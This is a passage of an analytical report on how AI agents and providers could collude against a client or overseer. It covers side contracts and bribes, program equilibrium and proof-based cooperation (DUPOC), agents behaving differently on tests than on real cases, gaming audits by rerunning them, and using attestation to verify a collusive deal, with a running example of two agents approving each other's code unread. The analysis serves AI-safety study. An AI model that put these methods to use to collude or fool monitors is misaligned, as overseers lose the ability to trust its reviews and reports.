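The Prisoner's contract fails if the providers can make each other a binding promise. In the Colluder's contract, the two providers, a leader and a follower, agree on a made-up answer, and each puts down a side deposit *t* = 60. The leader adds a bribe *b* = 2. If both send the agreed answer, they get their side deposits back and the follower keeps the bribe. If only one does, that provider receives all the money in the side contract. If neither does, each gets its own money back.

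| | Follower computes the answer | Follower sends the agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leader computes the answer | 4, 4 | −43, 22 |
| Leader sends the agreed answer | 20, −41 | 8, 12 |

Betrayal used to pay 19. It now pays the follower 19 − 60 = −41, and the leader even less, because the leader also loses the bribe. Each provider does better by sending the agreed answer, whatever the other does. The leader proposes the deal, the follower accepts, and the client pays full price for a made-up answer that passed the client's check.

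The bribe has to be smaller than *c*, because the leader gains only the 6 it saves by not computing. The side deposit *t* must exceed *w* − *c* + *d* − *ch* + *d* − *b*, which comes to 57. If each provider could count on the other to keep the deal, a little over 9 would deter betrayal. With the larger deposit, the follower does best by sending the agreed answer even if the leader does something unexpected, such as sending nothing.

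The deposits are large for a job that pays 10. The leader has to lock up 102, including the deposit the client requires, to raise its payoff from 4 to 8. This matters less if the job takes only minutes, because the providers soon get the money back and can reuse it. Dong and colleagues still worry that a provider with many clients would need a large cash reserve.

They ran their contracts on Ethereum, a public blockchain, when one ether, its currency, cost $87.32. The Colluder's contract cost $0.42 in fees, and the Prisoner's contract cost $0.65. If the amounts in the example were in dollars, cheating would raise the providers' joint payoff from $8 to $20, and the $0.42 fee would be less than 4% of that gain.

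Dong and colleagues point out that several earlier schemes for checking outsourced computation have the same weakness. Some assumed that the providers could not communicate. Another assumed that they could communicate but could not make enforceable promises, and a side contract of this kind could make collusion the equilibrium in that scheme too.

### Paying one colluder to report the other

The client could offer honest providers a larger bonus, but the colluders could then raise their side deposits. To avoid this race, Dong and colleagues designed the Traitor's contract, which rewards a provider for reporting the deal while appearing to keep it. Competition authorities similarly offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses.

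The leader first signs the side contract and puts in its money. The follower then tells the client about the offer, and the two enter a Traitor's contract. The client locks up 65, which is *w* + 2*d* − *ch*, and the follower locks up 25 to cover the referee's fee if the report is false. The follower signs the side contract only after both deposits are locked.

The follower now delivers two answers. It sends the made-up answer under the Prisoner's contract. This satisfies the side contract, which returns the follower's deposit and pays it the bribe. The follower also computes the real answer and delivers it under the Traitor's contract. The client then calls the referee even though the two answers in the Prisoner's contract match.

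The referee finds that both providers cheated, so each loses its deposit of 40. The client pays the follower 65 and returns its 25. After the bribe of 2 and the computing cost of 6, the follower ends up with −40 + 65 + 2 − 6 = 21, compared with 12 if it had kept quiet. The leader loses its deposit and the bribe, a total of 42. Since the leader can foresee this, it never makes the offer and earns 4 by working honestly.

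The leader can't avoid a loss by signing the side contract and then computing the real answer, because it would forfeit its side deposit and end up with −43. A provider that reports a nonexistent deal loses the 25, so its payoff falls from 4 to −21. The client can afford the reward because it collects 80 in forfeited deposits. It pays the referee 25 and the follower 65, for a net cost of 10, half of what two honest answers would have cost.

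### Can the side contract react to a report?

The remedy works only if the colluders' contract doesn't depend on the report. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's examples, an architect and a builder have a contract under which the architect can be fined and the money given to a third party. The builder and the third party might secretly agree to trigger the fine and share it. But the original judge hears the case in private, so the third party can claim that it never received any money, and a judge enforcing the side contract can't tell whether that is true. For the same reason, Baliga and Sjöström want the original judge to keep any whistleblowing secret. If a judge enforcing a side contract could verify the report, the contract could be used to punish the person who made it.

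Dong and colleagues put their contracts on a public ledger. Cryptography hides the task and the answers but not the existence of a contract or a call to the referee. In their design, the client calls the referee about matching answers only after a report of collusion. The colluders could therefore add a clause that destroys both deposits in their side deal whenever the client makes such a call.

With the numbers above, a follower would get 21 − 60 = −39 for reporting and still get 12 for keeping quiet, so the leader could again offer the deal safely. Dong and colleagues argue that a counter-contract is pointless because once the referee steps in, a provider's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. That is true of the payments they consider, but this clause would make the referee's involvement itself costly. The client could make reporting the better choice by adding more than 51 to the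 reward, but the colluders could raise their deposits again in response.

Dong and colleagues assume that the client is "lazy" and calls the referee only when it has clear evidence of a problem. A client could do without informers if it sometimes had the referee check matching answers at random. Before any bribe, cheating together pays each provider 10 if the answers go unchecked and −40 if they are checked, so the average payoff is 10 − 50*q* when the referee checks with probability *q*. This is less than the 4 from honest work once *q* is above 12%. The two providers then have no joint gain to divide, so no bribe or side deposit can make the deal attractive to both.

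These checks would cost the client about 3 per job, while the Traitor's contract costs nothing as long as nobody colludes. The client would also have to bind itself to carry out the checks, because it could save money by skipping them once it believed the providers were honest. A smart contract that picked jobs to check at random could help the client bind itself.

### Referees, repeatable answers and outside money

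Every version of the scheme needs a referee that the providers can't corrupt, which raises Tirole's problem again, with the referee as the supervisor. In the example, a leader that faces exposure would gain 50 if the referee declared the made-up answer correct, since its payoff would rise from −42 to 8. If a tenth of any bribe is lost in transfer, the client would have to pay the referee 45 for an honest verdict.

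The task must also have one answer that honest providers can reproduce. Dong and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers in a computation so that both providers get the same result. This works for many calculations, but two honest reviews of the same code will rarely match word for word. The contract treats every wrong answer as cheating, because the client would struggle to prove intent.

Even occasional honest mistakes can make such a contract unattractive. Suppose an honest provider gets a wrong answer with probability *e*, independently of the other provider, and two mistaken providers give different answers. Honest work then pays 4 − 35*e* − 15*e*² on average. At a 5% error rate, this falls from 4 to about 2.2. Above roughly 11%, an honest provider loses money and would turn down the job. A client could lower the deposit, but if it fell below 31, joint cheating would pay better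 than betrayal.

Dong and colleagues also assume that no money comes from outside. Suppose a rival of the client pays each provider *g* if the client accepts a false answer. Joint cheating then pays each provider 10 + *g*. If *g* is more than 9, this exceeds the 19 from betrayal, so the providers can collude without a side contract. Above that same threshold, the follower would also earn more by keeping quiet about a side contract (12 + *g*) than by reporting it (21). The client can fix both problems by raising its deposit above 31 + *g*, as long as it knows how large *g* might be. The same problem arises without any payment if an agent benefits from the false answer itself, for example because the answer hides an earlier mistake.

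The client and the follower also have to sign the Traitor's contract before the providers' deadline for delivering answers. A leader could therefore wait until shortly before the deadline and make an offer that expires within seconds. By then the follower has probably computed the real answer and could hand it in, but the client would still have to receive the report, sign the contract and lock up 65. A client that handles reports by software could perhaps do this in time, but one that needs a manager's approval probably could not.

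### Copies of one AI model

Dong and colleagues treat the providers as two separate companies that each want as much money as possible. They explicitly rule out a single adversary that controls both. This is their most doubtful assumption when applied to two agents that run on the same AI model, since those agents may pursue the same goal.

If both agents care only about their combined payoff, the Traitor's contract has no effect. Keeping quiet gives them 20 together, while reporting gives them 21 − 42 = −21. The client can't solve this with a larger reward. To make reporting attractive, the reward would have to raise their total above 20, which is more than the 8 they get from honest work, so they would do best by staging a collusion in order to report it.

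Partial loyalty can also stop an agent from reporting. Suppose the follower values each of the leader's points at a fraction *a* of one of its own. Reporting gains the follower 9 points and loses the leader 50, so the follower keeps quiet if *a* is above 0.18. The same threshold applies to betrayal under the Prisoner's contract. A larger client deposit counters this by increasing the gain from reporting. For an agent that values the other's points half as much as its own, the deposit would have to be more than 72 instead of 31.

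Copies of the same agent may not need a side contract. An agent that expects its copy to make the same decision only has to compare two outcomes, in which they get 10 each if both cheat and 4 each if both work. To cheat, they must also send the same made-up answer, which they may well do if they have the same input and the same random numbers. The fixed random numbers that make honest answers comparable could therefore help the agents cheat without exchanging a message.

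The comparison can fail even when both agents do their best. If both copies make the same mistake, their answers match, the client pays both, and nobody calls the referee. A referee that runs on the same model might also repeat the mistake. Using different models for the two agents and the referee would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may still share some errors.

The effect of a deposit also depends on who owns it. If one company runs both copies and funds their accounts, a forfeited deposit only moves the company's money around, and the threat of forfeiture deters only agents that try to protect their own balance. If two rival firms each run a copy of the model, each firm has its own money at stake and good reason to report the other. But the agent that receives the offer may be the only one on its side that knows about it, and it would report the offer only if it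 were trying to get the reward for its firm.

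## What can agents sustain when they can verify each other's code?

A deposit works only if the agents have something to lock up and someone reliable to hold it. Agents that can read each other's code may need neither, because each can make its behavior depend on what the other's program will do. Most research on such agreements uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it applies directly to A and B. In their game, "cooperating" still means approving the other agent's code unread, and "defecting" means checking it honestly.

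### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The idea goes back to a 1988 article by Howard, according to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave it its standard form. He started from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. Instead of choosing a move, each player hands in a program, which reads the other player's program and then makes the move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can hand in this one:

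*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If A and B both submit this program, they are in a program equilibrium. Each gets 2, and an agent that switched to any other program would get at most 0, because its partner would then check honestly.

The threat to end a deal in later rounds works only if the agents meet again and notice cheating soon enough. When they can verify each other's code, A's program responds to B's program before either agent moves, so the deal holds even in a single meeting. But the agents still need a shared expectation that they will collude, because honest checking remains an equilibrium. If A submits a program that always checks, B can do no better than check as well.

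All this assumes that the program B reads is the one A runs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists three obstacles: an agent may be unable to inspect all of the other's code, someone may change the code after inspection, and imperfect information may prevent complete verification. Remote attestation might help against later changes.

### What the folk theorem allows

Programs can support many deals besides equal cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a general result, and *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proved a stronger one for two players. Game theorists call such results folk theorems because the original, about repeated games, was well known among them before anyone published it.

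In the model of Kalai and colleagues, each player chooses a commitment device, which picks the player's move according to which device the other player has chosen. A program that reads another program is one example. Let γ be a joint plan that gives a probability to each pair of moves, and let *uᵢ*(γ) be player *i*'s average payoff under that plan. For any two-player game with finitely many moves, there is a set of devices with which the players can sustain the payoffs of γ in equilibrium exactly when, for each player *i* and opponent *j*,

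*uᵢ*(γ) ≥ min over σⱼ of max over σᵢ of *uᵢ*(σᵢ, σⱼ).

Here σᵢ and σⱼ are the players' strategies, which may be random. The right-hand side is the payoff player *i* can still get when *j* tries to minimize it. Two players can therefore sustain any plan that gives each of them at least that payoff.

In the code-review game, A can hurt B most by checking honestly, which leaves B with 0. A and B can therefore sustain any plan that gives each an average of at least 0, including very unequal ones. Suppose only B approves without reading in two-thirds of the reviews, and both do in the rest. A then averages 2⅔ points and B averages 0, yet B can't gain by backing out. Verifiable code could therefore sustain a wide range of plans, but A and B would still have to agree on one, much as cartel members have to agree on market shares.

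To follow a random plan like this one, the agents need a lottery that neither can rig. Kalai and colleagues use one in which each side contributes a random choice and the two choices together decide the result.

Conditional promises can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment device respond only to the other device (here, the wording of the other shop's advertisement), not to the resulting price. Shops already make promises of this kind openly to customers. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research on markets with few sellers, which found that if sellers promise to match their competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price becomes each seller's best choice whatever the others do.

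In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) extended the theorem to players with private information, such as a country that wants to hide a weak point in its defenses. The devices they describe reveal a player's information only to a partner whose device will do the same, and punish other partners without revealing anything. In principle, rival firms that keep their costs secret could use such devices to agree on a price. DiGiovanni and Clifton noted that existing systems at the time lacked these abilities.

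### Why identical code is a poor test

Tennenholtz's program treats a partner as a cheat if the partner's code has one extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call his equilibria "very brittle." DiGiovanni and Clifton report that Peters and Szentes raised a similar objection to the devices of Kalai and colleagues, which cooperate only with the exact devices in the equilibrium. Two agents would have to agree on the same text beforehand, and an overseer might notice. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical for agents, and that their ways of implementing commitments may be incompatible.

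Copies of one agent avoid the problem because they start with the same code. Agents from rival firms need a test that depends on what the partner's program does rather than how it is written.

### A program that looks for a proof

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation." DUPOC searches all possible mathematical proofs of up to *k* characters for one that shows the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects if it doesn't.

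Nobody can cheat a DUPOC program as long as its proof rules lead only to true conclusions. If A runs DUPOC, it approves B's code unread only after proving that B will do the same for A.

When A and B both run DUPOC, both approve if *k* is large enough. This is counterintuitive because each agent approves only if it finds a proof that the other approves. It seems that neither search could succeed, so both agents would reach the limit and check honestly. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% wrongly expected this outcome.

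The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that a set of proof rules can prove that a certain statement would be true if it had a proof. By Löb's theorem, the same rules can then prove the statement itself. In this case, the statement is "A and B both approve." It would be true if it had a short enough proof, because both programs would find the proof and approve. The argument has four steps:

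1. Construct a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself: "If Ψ has a proof, then A and B both approve." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The proof rules can confirm that it has one. Combining this fact with Ψ gives a proof that A and B both approve.
3. The programs find that proof and approve. So if Ψ has a proof, A and B both approve. But that is Ψ itself, so steps 2 and 3 amount to a proof of Ψ.
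4. Since Ψ has a proof, A and B both approve.

The proofs also have to fit within *k* characters, and an earlier theorem by Critch guarantees that they do once *k* is large enough.

DUPOC programs don't need a contract, deposit or later round to cooperate. Their code can differ, and can even be in different programming languages, as long as each program can prove what the other will do. A DUPOC program won't cooperate with a partner whose code is too complex to analyze.

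The same logic can also prevent collusion. CUPOD, a more trusting program, cooperates (here, colludes) unless it finds a proof that the other will defect (here, check honestly). If A and B both run CUPOD, they check each other's code honestly, because the self-fulfilling proof is now that both will check.

Critch and colleagues could not settle what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. An agent that cooperates by default would lose a point to a partner that demands proof of cooperation.

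### Running the other program instead

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to do without proofs. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the partner's program would act against it and copies that action. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

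If A and B both use this program, each simulation contains another simulation. The chain ends because each level has a probability ε of cooperating without running another simulation. If ε is 5%, the chain runs to 20 levels on average. Each level then copies the cooperation at the level below, so A and B both approve. Against a partner that always checks, the program approves only 5% of the time, and that partner averages 0.15 points instead of the 2 it could have had.

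As Cooper and colleagues point out, programs of this kind treat two partners alike if the partners act alike. Simulation may also suit agents built on neural networks better than proofs do, since an agent can run a copy of a network that it can't analyze. But a partner that recognizes the simulation could cooperate in it and then defect in the real game.

### When agents see only part of each other

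Many agents will have much less information about each other than their full code would provide. An agent may know only its partner's model family, or it may be able to send the partner test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this with a finite list of possible programs and a transparency map, τ. If agent B runs program π, agent A's program receives τ(π), a belief that assigns a probability to each program on the list. Full transparency means that τ(π) gives π a probability of 1, and no transparency means that τ(π) is the same whatever B runs.

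In this model, a player has undetectable deviations if it can change what it does without changing what the other player sees. More exactly, for every program π that the player might run, every belief μ that it might receive and every move *x*, the list must contain a program ρ such that

τ(ρ) = τ(π), and ρ plays *x* when it receives μ.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria lead only to the outcomes that were already Nash equilibria of the original game. The theorem covers players who each pick one program, not players who choose randomly among programs.

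The code-review game illustrates the proof. Suppose A and B approve each other's code in a program equilibrium. B can swap in a program that looks the same to A but checks honestly. A's program receives the same belief as before and still approves, so B gets 3 instead of 2. Since B gains by switching, the original programs were not in equilibrium.

In this game, one agent that can deviate undetectably is enough to prevent collusion. Suppose only B can. By the same argument, B checks honestly in any equilibrium. A would then get −1 by approving but can secure at least 0 with a program that always checks, so A checks too.

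If A tests B on 1,000 sample submissions, B can behave as promised on those and differently on everything else. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests can deter cheating only if an agent can't tell them from real cases, which is also a concern for people who evaluate AI systems.

The theorem's condition is strict, because B can no longer cheat undetected if A can observe even one feature that every approving program has and every checking program lacks. But agents that fail the condition will not necessarily collude. Duclaux and colleagues used simulations to see how often programs end up cooperating.

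### Eight programs with full transparency

Duclaux and colleagues used the same payoffs as the code-review game (3, 2, 0 and −1) and a library of eight programs. One always cooperates and one always defects. Four simulate the partner against simple test programs and base their move on the result. The last two are DUPOC and CUPOD. The researchers worked out how each pair would play and verified the results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

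With full transparency, the library has 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which one can construct all the others. They form three groups:

| Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff for each player |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 2 |
| 1 | 61% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 |

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when every program can read every other. DUPOC is the only program that appears in all the fully cooperative equilibria, and in each of them both players choose it with a probability of at least 1/9.

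To find out which equilibrium a population would reach, the researchers simulated programs that meet at random and become more common when they earn more than average. They ran the simulation from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs. Every run ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in all of them. In 955 runs, it shared the population with the program that always cooperates and with one that copies how its partner treats an unconditional cooperator.

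The results depend somewhat on which programs are in the library. Removing CUPOD made no difference. Adding two programs, one that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC and one that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, reduced the share of fully cooperative populations to 97.5%, and 23 of the 1,000 were still stuck in full defection when the simulation ended. With two more proof-based programs, the share was 100% again.

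The outcomes of two pairings in the main library also depend on an unsolved question, whether DUPOC can prove within its length limit that its partner will cooperate. In both pairings, the partner simulates how DUPOC plays against the program that always defects. DUPOC would therefore have to prove that its own proof search fails in that simulation, and this proof may be too long. The main results are based on the assumption that it is. If the proof does fit within the limit, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation and the other 41 remain in full defection.

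Nearly all the random starting mixtures contain a fair number of every program, whereas an overseer would hope to start with agents that check honestly. A population made up almost entirely of honest checkers isn't safe either. Suppose 99% of agents always check and 1% run DUPOC. A DUPOC agent gets 0 when it meets a checker and 2 when it meets another DUPOC agent, so it averages 0.02. Checkers average 0, so DUPOC spreads, though slowly at first.

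This result assumes that the highest-scoring programs multiply, but in practice the principal decides which agents to copy. The company in the code-review example would select for collusion if it kept whichever version earned the most credit, and against collusion if it kept the version whose approved code later turned out to have the fewest faults.

### How much transparency collusion needs

For the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues gave every program in a run the same level of caution. A program with a caution of 80% cooperates only if it believes there is at least an 80% chance that its partner is one it would cooperate with.

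The researchers measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that a signal removes on average. One type of signal made programs look alike if they behaved alike, and the other if their code was similar. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution | Signals about behavior | Signals about code |
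|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 80% and signals about behavior, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and both players cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

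Some of these thresholds are low. If there are eight equally likely programs to begin with, a transparency of 0.14 leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among six. A transparency of 0.48 leaves about as much as a choice among three.

More capable agents might need even less transparency. In these simulations, any transparency above zero makes the partner's true program the likeliest candidate, if only by a little. An agent that knew this could identify its partner by picking the likeliest candidate. The programs in the library instead only add up probabilities and compare the total with their caution level, so the thresholds partly reflect this simple rule.

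Whether there is a single threshold also depends on the unsolved question about proof lengths. If the proofs do fit, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also becomes possible in separate ranges of lower transparency. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether greater transparency always leads to more cooperation.

### What language models do with each other's code

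The programs in these results were designed by hand and are only a few lines long. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read and write such programs.

The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct with the strategies' names hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models had more trouble with strategies that involve chance. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

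Agents may be able to collude without proof of what each other's code will do, relying instead on a reader that is right 88% of the time. Suppose that A and B each approve if they judge that the other's program is willing to approve, and that each judgment is correct with probability *q*. An agent that keeps to this rule averages 3*q* − *q* = 2*q*. An agent that cheats by always checking averages 3(1 − *q*), because its partner sometimes misjudges it. Keeping to the rule does better if *q* is above 60%. At 88%, it averages 1.76, compared with 0.36 for cheating. But this assumes that cheats don't disguise their code, and a skilled programmer could write code that misleads a reader that doesn't insist on proof.

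In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on the open-weight model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. The programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid, gain a point for each coin they take, and lose two when the other player takes a coin of their color. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code while playing. The agents then saw the results and the opponent's code and wrote new programs, ten times in all. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their own payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

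The agents adapted to each other. GPT-4o judged that only 9.9% of the later programs had no link to the opponent's previous program. But the programs themselves mostly stopped reading the opponent's code after the first attempt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate which type of agent would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff maximizers took over.

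These agents had little need for program equilibrium because each game had ten rounds, so they could reward and punish each other from one round to the next. A one-shot game would show more clearly whether language models use code to make deals they could not otherwise keep. The agents also had no overseer to harm. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which agents trained by trial and error did not learn to cooperate even though they were transparent to each other.

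### From short programs to AI agents

DUPOC searches for proofs by trying every possible string of characters, which is too slow to be practical. If there are 50 possible characters, each extra character in the proof makes the search about 50 times longer. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the searches in their library would find, without running them. For pairs such as two DUPOC programs, they showed only that *k* has to exceed some limit, which they didn't calculate.

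Critch and colleagues answer that the order of the search doesn't matter. If the first string both programs try is the right proof, they finish in a fraction of a second. Colluding agents could arrange this by sending the proof along with their code, because checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. Somebody still has to find the proof, but AI systems are getting good at that. In about two months, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues.

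A larger obstacle is that nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to get around this in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* by having agents express their strategies as source code, which a language model reads and improves in response to the other player's code. They report success in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food on a grid. These mainly test coordination, and they don't show whether agents would keep a deal that each is tempted to break.

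A and B could use source code in the same way. Each could route its verdicts through a short program that approves the other's submissions without review if the other has installed a matching program, and otherwise passes them to its language model for an honest review. Approving everything would be easier to verify than reviewing well, because the model plays no part in these approvals and B would not have to understand how it works. B would only have to know that A's verdicts come from the short program and that the model can't send a different verdict by another route.

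How easily agents could arrange this depends on who controls the software. In the code-review example, the company decides what A and B can install, and it can read the short program as easily as B can. Two rival firms, however, could each install a pricing program of this kind, and neither would have a reason to object.

More selective deals are harder to write as short programs. If A agreed to overlook only the faults in B's code that the company was unlikely to discover, A would need its neural network to identify those faults. B would then have to predict the network's judgment, and neither a short program nor today's proofs would let it do so.

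## Would certificates for AI agents supply what a collusive agreement needs?

B can rely on a short program that approves B's code only if B knows that A is running that program. Remote attestation can show this. Since 2025, companies and researchers have designed certificates for AI agents, many of which use remote attestation, mostly so that strangers can do honest business. Whether such certificates could also support a collusive agreement depends on what they prove and who can check the proof.

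### How remote attestation works

Suppose A's reviewing program runs in a trusted execution environment and B wants to check it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The hardware measures the program as it loads. The measurement is a hash, a short string that works as a fingerprint because changing even one character of the program gives a different string.
2. B sends a fresh challenge, a random number that nobody could have known in advance.
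3. The hardware puts the fingerprint and the challenge into a report and signs it with a key that the machine's operator should not be able to reach. The program can add a hash of its latest output, which ties that output to the report.
4. B checks the signature. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the hardware maker, such as Intel or AMD.
5. B compares the fingerprint with a reference value, which is the fingerprint of the program it expects A to run.

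The challenge stops A from reusing an old report from a time when it still ran the agreed program.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published an architecture for this procedure. It gives separate roles to the machine that produces the report, the verifier that appraises it, and the party that relies on the result. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tried the procedure on a software imitation of a security chip, with a stand-in for the fingerprint of an AI model. Swapping the stand-in produced a mismatch, and an old report failed a new challenge. A forged record of the agent's action also failed, because its hash differed from the one in the signed report. Sokolov notes that the test shows the steps fit together but does not show that real hardware is secure.

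### Who the agent is

Much of the standards work on agents deals with identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating an agent like any other program on a company's servers. The agent gets a unique identifier and a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential soon expires, so the issuing system can recheck the agent at each renewal. That check may include attestation, but the proposal doesn't require it. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the draft, whose authors work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta.

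*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% still run them on shared access keys. An agent with a shared key can't prove to a partner which agent it is.

A lasting identity would help A and B build reputations only if the issuer limits how many identities an operator can get. Knowing an agent's identity is also not enough to predict what it will do. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the same model can respond differently to the same input, and that a malicious message can change an agent's goals just after the agent proves its identity.

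Agents that use A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, advertise their skills in an Agent Card. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that the contents of these cards are the agents' own claims. Recording a card on a blockchain preserves the claims but doesn't make them more accurate.

### Which program and model it runs

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) calls for an identity that covers an agent's code, model and dependencies together. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system in which agents attach this kind of identity to their messages so that others can check it before working with them.

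Such an identity is harder to prove if the model runs outside the secure hardware. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the agents ran in secure hardware on Amazon's cloud but sent their questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet. A program in the secure hardware can prove which service it called, but B would have to trust the provider about which model answered.

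A fingerprint also means little to someone who doesn't have the program, because it then confirms only that something with that fingerprint is running (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*). A partner with a copy of A's program could compute the fingerprint and recognize it in the report, while an overseer without a copy would learn only that A runs some program. The report can therefore prove more to a partner than to an overseer, unless the overseer allows A to run only programs it has approved.

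Zero-knowledge proofs can show that secret code has some property, but Allen and colleagues object that such a proof doesn't show that the agent B is dealing with runs that code. Many of the properties that matter, such as the absence of security flaws, are also hard to express in the form these proofs need.

### How it will behave

For a collusive deal, B needs to know what A will do. Jin and colleagues' system comes closer to showing this than an identity credential does, because it proves that a particular guardrail ran. A guardrail is a filter that blocks unsafe or false messages. A public program contains the guardrail and passes the agent's messages through it. The hardware measures this program, which then loads the developer's private agent. With each answer, a user can get a signed report that covers the public program, the question and the answer.

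In simulated attacks, the users' checks caught every change to the guardrail's code, the report or the answer. The secure hardware slowed the agents by 25–38%, and the machine cost $0.19 an hour instead of $0.01.

Jin and colleagues warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety." One guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test. A dishonest developer could study the public guardrail and build an agent that gets past it. The hardware doesn't measure the private agent, so a flaw in the public program might let the agent avoid the guardrail altogether.

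These weaknesses matter less for a short program that approves everything B submits, because it doesn't have to judge anything, while a guardrail has to recognize unsafe text in its many forms. Certified code is therefore a good guide to behavior when the task is to follow a simple rule, but a poor one when the work is open-ended, such as a careful review.

If a program is secret or too complex to read, an audit can replace reading it. In Imamura's design, a public auditing program runs in secure hardware, examines the secret code and issues a signed statement linking the code's fingerprint to the result. Another public program builds the finished software from the source code and certifies that the software came from that code. B can then match the fingerprint in A's report to the audited code without seeing the code. The same method could certify a model's score on a test. Imamura has built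 only a small version, which scans Python scripts for security flaws. Allen and colleagues describe a scheme in which a language model does the auditing, but they leave open how reliably it would catch code written to deceive it.

Developers can also run many audits and show only the favorable results, as Imamura points out. If A keeps the deal 90% of the time, at random, it has a 12% chance of passing every trial in a 20-trial audit. If it can take the audit 20 times, it has a more than 92% chance of getting at least one perfect result. Imamura advises verifiers to specify which audits they require. To keep A from benefiting from repeat attempts, B would also have to choose the random numbers, so that every audit of the same code gave the same result.

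Even an honest audit is only a test, so if an agent can tell the audit from real cases, Duclaux and colleagues' theorem on undetectable deviations still rules out a deal with it.

But colluders can accept weaker evidence than overseers can. If B approves A's code with probability *r*, A averages 3*r* − 1 points by approving B's. When *r* is above one third, this is more than the 0 points A gets if both check honestly. A would still average 0.62 points with a partner that kept the deal 54% of the time. Few companies would accept a safety check that failed nearly half the time. But A would score even higher by cheating, so B also needs evidence about A.

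### Triggers, money and issuers

If A and B also put down deposits, the contract needs an observable fact that triggers payment. Programs called oracles supply contracts with data from outside the blockchain. As Allen and colleagues explain, an oracle can prove that data came from a particular website but not that the data is correct. That proof may be enough for a price cartel, because many sellers publish their prices online. But A's verdicts are in the company's own review system, and the company decides who can read them.

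The agents also need money they control. Allen and colleagues report that the new payment systems for agents run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, tokens whose value follows the dollar. Two large issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze their tokens and have done so to enforce sanctions. The authorities may therefore be able to have the deposit frozen even if nobody can change the contract.

Control over money depends on who holds the cryptographic keys. Kasselman and colleagues write that the language model "MUST NOT have access to an agent's credentials." The software around the model keeps them. This prevents the model from leaking the keys or handing them over, but the model can still request actions that the software signs. The company therefore also needs rules about what the software may sign.

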